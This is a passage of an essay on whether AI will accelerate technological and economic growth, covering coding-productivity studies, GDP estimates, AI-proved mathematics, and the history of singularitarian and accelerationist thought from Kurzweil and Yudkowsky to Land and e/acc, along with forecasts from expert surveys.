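Programming is a good place to look for what slows acceleration down, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted it early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

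The gains were smaller at each step closer to users. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The researchers also checked four large app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use. People have limited time for apps, so some of the new ones may have taken users from others.

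Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra human effort to match, and at anything below 1, human effort sets a limit on output. As an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight in a standard production formula, with AI's contribution x and human effort h both starting at 1:

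output = (½x^(−3) + ½h^(−3))^(−1/3)

Raising x to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by 24%, not far from the 30% rise in releases. Even an infinite x would raise output by only 26%, so in this example almost all the possible gain has already happened, and any more must come from the human side. But if AI takes over the human tasks too, h rises along with x and the limit disappears.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. The monthly average per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

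This suggests that pressure from managers can get more out of the tools. But spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, and that figure excludes one of the tools and the time people spent on reviews. The company had turned the measure into a target, so developers could have met part of it by splitting their work into smaller changes. A pull request is also several steps away from a useful program.

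### GDP and productivity

The effects are hard to see in the economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the US economy would look without the boom in data centres. He puts spending on data centres and on computing and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of the increase went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. The buildout therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

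These figures count what companies spend to build data centres and what shareholders spend out of their gains. They leave out anything extra that workers produce with AI, so they don't measure how useful AI is. Furman sees some signs of productivity gains, but calls them "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

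Labour productivity can also rise because firms use their workers and machines more intensively. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect and that of extra equipment. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. Estimates for a single year are noisy, but this one shows no sign of an AI boom.

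The data are also too early to rule out a large effect later. Most of the Fed paper's analysis dates from June 2026, and the paper says AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Furman gave one reason for the delay in an interview for Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Some firms are paying people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. If the first two groups follow the third, productivity will dip and then climb, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

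In the same interview, Furman predicted that labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would then double in 28 years instead of 47, compared with about seven years at 10%. An extra percentage point a year, which adds up to about 10% over a decade, would be a great success for economic policy. But 2.5% is far below the growth rate in even Christiano's slow takeoff, in which the world economy grows by 19% a year for four years.

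Other economists have been more pessimistic than Furman. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated that year that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66% over a decade. He assumed that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of the economy's tasks in that time. That assumption now looks low because AI agents have since become able to do hours of programming, but his method shows how much the productivity gain depends on the share of tasks automated.

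### Mathematics, where little stands in the way

In mathematics, AI faces few of these obstacles. A proof needs no laboratory, factory, customer or permit. A computer can also do much of the checking, if the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. In 2026, progress was far faster in mathematics than in fields with more of these obstacles, as expected if the obstacles explain why AI has had little effect on GDP.

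On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 63% of the 372 papers solve the problem completely, and another 27% solve special cases. Lean certificates cover 42%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million.

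The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved it with the company's internal models. It counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is an annual pace 16 times the previous record of four in a year. Adoption was no obstacle either. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old solved several problems with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

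People still contribute to this work, mostly at the start and end. According to VentureBeat, they choose the questions, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results. The need for interpretation may limit how useful the proofs are outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some practical. Reading that many papers takes people a long time. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, but adds that anyone happy to do so could leave the understanding to AI too.

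The results show that AI can speed up a whole field more than tenfold once the slow steps are gone. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because few of the theorems help anyone build better AI systems, so the work does not feed back on itself as AI research can. Some of the burst also comes from a backlog that mathematicians had built up over decades and that can run out.

### Whether AI can do the slow steps too

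People who expect explosive growth accept that bottlenecks limit acceleration but doubt that the bottlenecks will last. Amdahl's law treats the slow tenth of the work as fixed. The limit on the overall speedup doubles if AI learns to do half of that tenth, and disappears if AI learns to do all of it. As a small example, mathematicians used to need months or years to check a difficult proof, and Lean can now do much of that work.

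In 2023 the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the objections to explosive growth, by which they meant about 30% a year, enough to double output in less than three years. They found such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, because that would restore the old link between output and the number of workers. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted, since regulation or a few tasks that are hard to automate could prevent such growth.

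Slow organisations may hold back acceleration less if new ones can replace them. A company that starts with AI doesn't have to retrain anyone or abandon old procedures, just as a new factory could install small electric motors from the beginning. An AI worker that can use email and ordinary software might also fit into an existing company much as a remote employee does, in which case the company would need far less reorganisation than factories did.

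Narayanan and Kapoor give two good reasons why AI may not speed things up. First, it often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the obstacle is a regulation or another outside constraint. Air traffic controllers, for example, still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. Second, extra output can cancel out in competitive fields. If both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the court doesn't reach a better verdict any sooner.

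*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that many of these barriers will resist better AI more than people assume, but separates them from the question of how fast the models themselves improve. The normal-technology argument is weakest on that question. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adapt, but an AI company can use its own models in its research the day it finishes them. As *Lab vs. Life* describes the disagreement, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges inside a laboratory that is fairly isolated from the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to learn from real use at every stage, so slow adoption would slow the research too. The 2026 evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that an AI company can speed up its research considerably without waiting for wider adoption, but not yet that it could reach superintelligence that way.

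### Delaying a singularity and preventing one

Slow adoption delays AI's effects on people outside the AI companies, though Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect this delay to last decades, not forever. It could also slow the models' progress, because customers pay for the chips. But if a company can raise enough money from investors, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't stop it from building a superintelligence. The superintelligence would then arrive in a world that AI had changed little, and people would have less time to prepare.

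Steps that take a minimum amount of physical time prevent a mathematical singularity, because Ord's condition requires the length of each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. They could still allow a break in history. Suppose every round of AI development includes a month of tests that nobody can shorten, and everything else becomes instant. That allows 12 rounds a year. If each round doubles the abilities of AI, they grow about 4,000-fold a year. This is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, but few people living through it would notice the difference from a singularity. If each round improves abilities by only 5%, they grow by about 80% a year, which people might well keep up with.

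A necessary task that only people can do slows acceleration more, because it limits how much AI can speed up the research. Once that limit is reached, further growth depends on the number of people doing the task. There could be no runaway explosion while only people could do it, although progress could still be drastically faster than today's. A runaway explosion would also be impossible if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, even with no people involved in the research.

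The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 study did some work badly, such as judging their own results, but AI may soon do this work well, and whether any task will stay beyond it is an open question. Governments could keep a human step in place by requiring a person to approve each new system before a company uses it to build the next. Such a rule would not disappear when the models improved, but it would work only if it applied to every leading developer and the people approving the systems understood them well enough to refuse.

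## Forecasting acceleration, steering it or pushing it

People can agree on how fast technology is accelerating and still disagree about what to do about it. Two people may both expect AI to surpass humans within ten years, but one may want it to happen sooner and the other may want governments to prevent it. The words "accelerationist" and "singularitarian" don't reliably distinguish these positions, because writers have used each word both for people who expect an outcome and for people who work towards it.

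### Yudkowsky's complaint about Kurzweil

*Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002) is the transcript of an online event where the two men took questions from the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but a singularity only in 2040, though Kurzweil had said the mid-2040s. Kurzweil replied that a machine able to pass the Turing test would not transform history immediately, because such machines would still have to develop into true superintelligences and other technologies would have to mature.

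Yudkowsky found this answer bizarre. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a mailing-list post from June 2002, he argued that Kurzweil was using "Singularity" to mean "the ordinary progress of technology". In Kurzweil's account, industry produces AI, then superhuman AI, then links between brains and computers, and none of these inventions changes the pace of the next. Yudkowsky had once asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Yudkowsky says Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

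Kurzweil's own curve for computing power supports the complaint. On that curve, the power that $1,000 buys takes about 9.5 years to rise from a thousandth of a human brain to one brain, and about 8.5 years to rise from one brain to a thousand. Growth speeds up slightly, as it does everywhere on the curve, with no jump at human level. In the chat, Kurzweil called human-level AI "merely" the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially.

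Yudkowsky was right that smarter minds do not alter the trend in Kurzweil's model, but "ordinary" is still a strange word for the forecast, because the trend alone leads to people merging with machines within half a century.

Yudkowsky's second charge was that Kurzweil's view leaves no room for action. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested that Kurzweil wanted to nudge the singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil instead measured success by whether he convinced an audience that the singularity would happen. Giving advice on how to improve the chances would mean admitting that it might not happen, so Kurzweil had a reason to avoid giving any.

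Some of Kurzweil's answers in the chat fit this description. When a programmer asked which projects he could help with, Kurzweil named none and said that the singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances. Yudkowsky asked both speakers what they would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge warned that arms races under time pressure would be the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

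But Kurzweil thought that human choices made some difference. He said that a total disaster could stop the process, though he considered one unlikely, and that a totalitarian government in control of technology would slow it. He also called an unstoppable engineered germ a "grave danger" and said people would need antiviral technology in time.

Yudkowsky still judged that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, since Kurzweil's readers might search for "Singularity" and find the institute where Yudkowsky worked. He said he would think better of Kurzweil's efforts if they included urging students to enter relevant professions or paying for research. Kurzweil later took steps in this direction, co-founding Singularity University in 2008 and joining Google in 2012 to work on machine learning.

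### Passive singularitarians

Max More had raised a similar worry four months earlier, in his exchange with Kurzweil. He feared that people would treat the singularity as salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew advocates of extreme longevity who apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died.

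Max More thought the danger was greatest when people expected the singularity at a particular moment, as the inevitable result of other people's work. He therefore disliked Vinge's description of a change that throws away all the old rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. He thought it came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". More believed the transition would take a lot of hard work and some luck, and that biological warfare or a culture that turned against change could prevent it.

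Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology could go badly wrong. But he denied that a cultural rebellion was likely to derail it. He wrote that halting progress was "essentially impossible" and compared ethical or legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around.

Kurzweil can consistently hold that nobody controls the pace of technological change and that people's choices still determine whether the outcome is good, just as people in a boat may be unable to slow the river but still able to steer.

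His evidence about the river is weaker. He points to the smooth trends in computing through wars and depressions, but a smooth trend doesn't mean that effort was unnecessary, as the growing amount of research behind Moore's law shows. The world wars also weren't attempts to stop computing, and Gardner Dozois, the science fiction editor who hosted the 2002 chat, pointed out that the Second World War sped technology up. The trends are therefore little evidence of what would happen if the main governments agreed to hold a technology back.

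### How the activists changed sides

The activist sense of "singularitarian" depends on the belief that the singularity is not inevitable. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky distinguished a natural event, which happens because people make it happen, from destiny, which happens whatever they do. He considered the singularity a natural event and gave this as the reason for working on it.

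A singularitarian in his sense also had to want a singularity for everybody. Someone who hoped to be the first to upload their mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind might bring about a singularity without being a singularitarian. He compared this with the word "libertarian", which does not cover people who want liberty only for themselves.

These activists had begun to organise before the *Principles* appeared. *LIST*, the charter of a mailing list that opened in March 1999, invited singularitarians to pool their "time, brains, influence, and money" to reach the singularity.

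Singularitarians wanted to reach the singularity quickly. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating it "as fast as possible". He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He most feared nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a very short global war. In his early strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

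He nevertheless opposed banning nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, prepare the way for laws against AI, and set enthusiasts for different technologies against each other. He compared trying to navigate the future by suppressing technologies to trying to steer a car "by shooting out the tires". He made an exception for stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

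He also estimated that 150,000 people die for each day of waiting, or about 55 million a year, which is 0.7% of the people now alive. If a friendly superintelligence would end death, and we count only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, when it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who expects a year of safety research to achieve this should want the delay, while someone who expects less from it should want speed. They can disagree about this even if they agree on when superintelligence will arrive and how fast it will improve.

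Yudkowsky continued to expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, but he eventually reversed his view of what they would do. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles* he still considered this probable, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would resemble kindness. By 2024 his institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. In 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

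Meanwhile, people began to use "singularitarian" in its milder senses again. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition requires more thought than Mark Plus's original one, but no activism. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

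A few people still use the label in an activist sense. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the futurist David Wood says he has "singularitarian" on his business card. He wants to steer acceleration, and in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* he warns that the transformation is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people don't pay attention, and looks for ways to make a good one more likely.

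### Nick Land's runaway process

Political accelerationism grew out of an argument about capitalism. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further, and suggested that they might "accelerate the process". Benjamin Noys later named this line of thought to oppose it. Henkin describes Noys's target as a set of nihilist impulses in French writing after 1968.

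The British philosopher Nick Land took the idea furthest. In 1994, while teaching at the University of Warwick, he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference there. It contains his best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The published version refers to a "technocapital singularity", which Epoch Magazine explains as the point at which markets, machines and intelligence become so closely connected that capitalism seems to run itself.

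Land explains the mechanism more clearly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which trade pays for industry, industry creates more to trade, and each keeps increasing the other. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature. He thinks capitalism's feedback process has no purpose except its own growth, and calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

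Land says very little about the shape of the growth curve and gives no growth law, measurement or date. Positive feedback alone does not imply runaway growth. If the feedback is weak, each doubling can take longer than the last. The feedback can also stop, as it did between population and ideas.

Land has a better argument about the time available for decisions. He thinks people wrongly assume that they will always have as long to deliberate as they had in the past. If a law takes three years to pass and the technology it covers doubles in ability every year, the technology will be eight times as capable when the law takes effect. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, AI could complete tasks more than 1,000 times as long after those three years. This growth is only exponential, so institutions could fall hopelessly behind without a mathematical singularity.

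But governments can act faster, or set limits in advance that don't depend on the latest technology. Land treats the loss of control as already under way and offers little evidence that these responses must fail.

Land makes a much stronger claim than Kurzweil about what happens to people, so accelerationists are not always more moderate than singularitarians. Land does not expect superintelligences to serve humans, whereas Kurzweil predicted in the 2002 chat that they would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who chose not to enhance themselves. Kurzweil expected superintelligences to meet all of those people's needs with a trivial part of their abilities and to honour them as ancestors.

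Kurzweil and Land both leave people little to decide, because Kurzweil thinks obstacles cannot stop progress and Land thinks humans do not control it. If Land is right, his own recommendation to go further into the process hardly matters. Some of his younger admirers drew a similar conclusion and called their position "unconditional accelerationism", which supports neither a left-wing nor a right-wing programme.

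### The manifesto that needs no singularity

Williams and Srnicek (2013), in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, wanted to separate technological progress from capitalism. They attributed the belief in a technological singularity to Land and rejected it. They thought he had confused speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they wrote, but only within fixed limits, whereas real acceleration is "navigational" and explores new directions. This resembles the physicist's use of the word, in which a car that rounds a bend at constant speed is accelerating.

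These accelerationists saw acceleration in the world's crises, including climate change, but not in its useful technology. They thought this technology was moving too slowly, and complained that patent wars and the search for profit had left people with little more than "marginally better consumer gadgetry". John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but work had instead spread into the rest of life.

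The slow growth of US productivity in that period partly supports them, but doesn't show that capitalism was to blame or that their alternative would do better. That alternative relies partly on economic planning. They cite Project Cybersyn, a computer system for running Chile's economy, and Soviet experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. They concede that both failed, but blame the political and technical limits of the time.

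Williams and Srnicek also expected less from technology than Kurzweil or Land. They called it necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action". Their medium-term goals were new left-wing research institutions, more popular control of the media and a rebuilt working-class movement. None of these requires a machine smarter than a person, and someone who expected technological progress to level off next year could support all three.

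Land dismissed the project, arguing that anything able to keep feeding acceleration must "by essence, be capital", so an anti-capitalist version could not gain momentum. This makes his conclusion true by definition. If a socialist government did speed up technology, he could call the result capital, so his argument is no reason to expect such a government to fail.

The left-wing version faded anyway. Srnicek and Williams avoided the label in their next book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), because so many people understood it differently. Noys thinks the movement failed because it never examined technology critically and mostly replaced a dislike of machines with enthusiasm for them. He also objects to accelerationists who treat technology as a mythical force rather than something people make and control. That criticism fits Land well and also applies to Kurzweil's river. It fits the 2013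 manifesto less well, because Srnicek and Williams wanted society to take control of technology.

### Effective accelerationism

The version of accelerationism that became popular in Silicon Valley began as a joke-filled campaign on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name plays on "effective altruism", a movement whose members had put much of their effort into preventing AI disasters. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

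*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he posted that July, argues from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Life does this well, intelligence does it better, and markets direct resources to whichever organisations do it best. It concludes that followers of e/acc should help this process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity", a phrase they share with Land. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon expects intelligence to need other materials to spread to the stars.

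The physics does not determine how quickly technology improves. When Verdon writes that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy, he is describing how much more probable some outcomes are than others. His claim is compatible with a singularity next year or with slow progress over a million years.

The step from physics to politics is also weak, because people may have good reasons to resist an outcome even if physics favours it. In a comment below the post, a reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients to return to the soil.

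Verdon defends free markets by arguing that nobody understands a complex economy well enough to control it from above, so it's better to let many people experiment and keep what works. This argument does not depend on the will of the universe. He supports it with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. The argument is reasonable for technologies whose failures are small, but not if one failed experiment could kill everyone, because then nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

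Many people who adopted the label meant something milder by it. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes a tweet by Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and said that "technological optimism" was at the core of e/acc and that its aim was to create as much human abundance as possible. A person can want abundance without expecting superintelligence, and someone who wants it for humans presumably cares whether humans survive. Someone with "e/acc" in their profile may therefore expect anything from cheaper energy to the replacement of humanity.

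### Who has moved since 2025

Political accelerationism has shifted further towards Land. Spike Art Magazine notes that several publications, including the *Financial Times*, ran articles about him in 2025, and that the television host Tucker Carlson discussed his old research group. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, whom she describes as an official White House adviser, lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land believes superintelligence will kill everyone, and followers in San Francisco ask whether they should bring it about as fast as possible.

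Land and Yudkowsky now make similar forecasts but draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky once came close to Land's position. In the *Principles* he considered what to do if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, and suggested that people might still share the goal of creating one. It seemed to him less pointless to die creating something better than to die of old age.

Max More's views have changed less. In 2002 he mainly worried that people would wait for a singularity instead of working for it. In his 2025 essays he considers how to avoid an intelligence explosion.

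The table below sorts people and texts by what they expect and what they want. Kurzweil belongs in neither column because he mainly forecasts and thinks nobody can do much about the pace. Land fits the left-hand column only loosely, since he recommends acceleration but doubts that humans are in charge of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are in the right-hand column because they want people to keep control of AI, although they expect its effects to come slowly even if nobody tries to delay it.

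| | Wants to speed technology up | Wants to slow it down or steer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a break in history** | Yudkowsky in 2000; *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025; David Wood of Transpolitica |
| **Does not rely on a break** | Williams and Srnicek in 2013; Garry Tan's version of e/acc | Narayanan and Kapoor |

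## How people are sorted in practice

The table below lists testable predictions for each of the five positions, from slowdown to sudden singularity. Hardly anyone has taken a stance on every point, so some entries follow from the logic of a position rather than from anything its supporters have written.

| Position | AI capabilities | Speed of research | Economic growth | Warning before a break | Forecasts beyond 2045 |
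|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Yearly gains shrink | Falls back to an ordinary pace | 3% a year or less | No break | Useful, because trends flatten |
| Steady exponential | Doubling times stay the same | Rises smoothly, with no jump when AI joins in | Close to past rates | No break | Useful where a trend has held for long |
| Surge | Doubling times shorten, then may lengthen | Several times faster, until slow steps limit it | Well above past rates, perhaps temporarily | Years to decades | Useful for broad outlines |
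| Gradual intelligence explosion | Doubling times keep shortening once AI does the research | At least ten times faster within a few years | 20% a year or more, after a delay | Years | Useful only as "if" statements |
| Sudden singularity | An ordinary trend, then a leap to superintelligence | Hundreds of times faster inside one project | Ordinary until the leap | Days to months | Close to worthless |

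A forecast of a slowdown becomes hard to defend if AI keeps improving at a constant or rising percentage rate into the 2030s. METR's shorter doubling times are already evidence against a slowdown in AI, although weak productivity growth is consistent with one in the economy as a whole. But an S-curve looks exponential until its midpoint, so a forecast of a slowdown is testable only if it gives a ceiling in advance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that Theodore Modis gave one for the internet in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to the early data and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had described his figure as notional, but his error shows how easily a forecaster can set a ceiling too low.

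The claim that growth is a steady exponential fails if the percentage growth rate changes and does not return to its old value. The rate rose in this way when the companies began training reasoning models. Supporters of the claim can treat one such change as the start of a new steady rate, but not if the rate changes every year or two.

The surge is the hardest position to refute because it allows for both acceleration and a later slowdown. It would be wrong if AI had been able to do most jobs for a decade and economic growth had stayed at its usual few percent. It would also be wrong if progress kept speeding up long after AI had taken over research, with no sign of the slow steps that Max More expects to limit it.

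The decisive period for testing the prediction of a gradual intelligence explosion begins when AI does nearly all AI research. If each doubling of software efficiency then took longer than the last, with computing power fixed, the prediction would be weaker, although better chips and more factories could still make it come true.

Before a sudden singularity begins, the world would look much as the other positions predict, so people who expect a sudden singularity and people who expect a gradual one may agree about everything anyone can measure. The best evidence against a sudden singularity would be a year or two in which AI did nearly all the research at several companies and none of them pulled far ahead.

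### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors have asked AI researchers the same question about an intelligence explosion since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and asked some of them this question. It presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents then rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

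The median answer was "about even", a chance of 41% to 60%, in 2016 (232 answers), 2022 (386) and 2023 (299). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 about 29% of respondents found the argument likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% found it unlikely or quite unlikely.

This stability is surprising because the same researchers' average forecast for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' views on what will follow human-level AI therefore seem to depend little on how soon they expect it.

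The question does not identify singularitarians very well. The argument is that the loop "could" speed up progress tenfold, so someone can accept it and still think a speed-up improbable. A tenfold speed-up within five years could also be a surge, a gradual explosion or a sudden explosion.

Two further questions, about what would follow once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, help to separate these. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. A typical researcher expects great acceleration eventually, doubts that it will come immediately, and considers it more likely than superintelligence. These answers fit surge best of the five positions.

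Most respondents would count as accelerationists if the test were believing that their own field had sped up. In 2016, 65% said it had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 11% said slower. But respondents disagreed about which pace they wanted. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster than the current pace, 35% chose slower and 27% chose no change.

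The wording of a survey question can affect which camp a researcher appears to belong to as much as the researcher's opinion does. Respondents who received one version of the form gave the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their median was 17 years away. Those who received another version gave the chance of its arrival by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

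In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom rejected the singularitarians' historical curves and relied on expert polls instead. Fisher and Severini argue that these polls may have turned singularitarian beliefs into what looked like independent evidence for them. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who answer questions about human-level AI are likely to take the subject seriously already. This is a good reason to distrust the early polls, although Grace and colleagues avoided part of the problem by inviting people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

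### The expert panel of 2026

A newer panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change as great as the rise of humans.

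On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Levels 9 and 10 are roughly what people mean by a break in history. Their combined chance was also 35%, so the experts considered a break about as likely as a change on the scale of electricity. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

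The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is a 40% chance overall, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not falls some years later.

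The same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039, below the 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Some of this gap may come from comparing averages with medians. But some experts evidently think AI could transform history without first matching professionals at everything, and a survey with questions only about AGI would misclassify them.

### Strong views of AI, mild views of growth

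In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues separated people's forecasts of AI from their forecasts of its effects on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

Everyone forecast US growth both overall and on the assumption that AI would progress slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as they do them. It can also compress years of research into months or even days. These are the median forecasts of annual growth in 2045–2049:

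| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

A person can hold nearly singularitarian views about machines and still expect steady economic growth. Even if research took days instead of years, as it would in an intelligence explosion, the economists thought output would take 20 years to double, compared with 28 in their overall forecast. That is slower growth than the roughly 4% a year the United States had from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is also far below the 19% a year in Paul Christiano's "slow" takeoff, although some of them forecast growth well above 10%.

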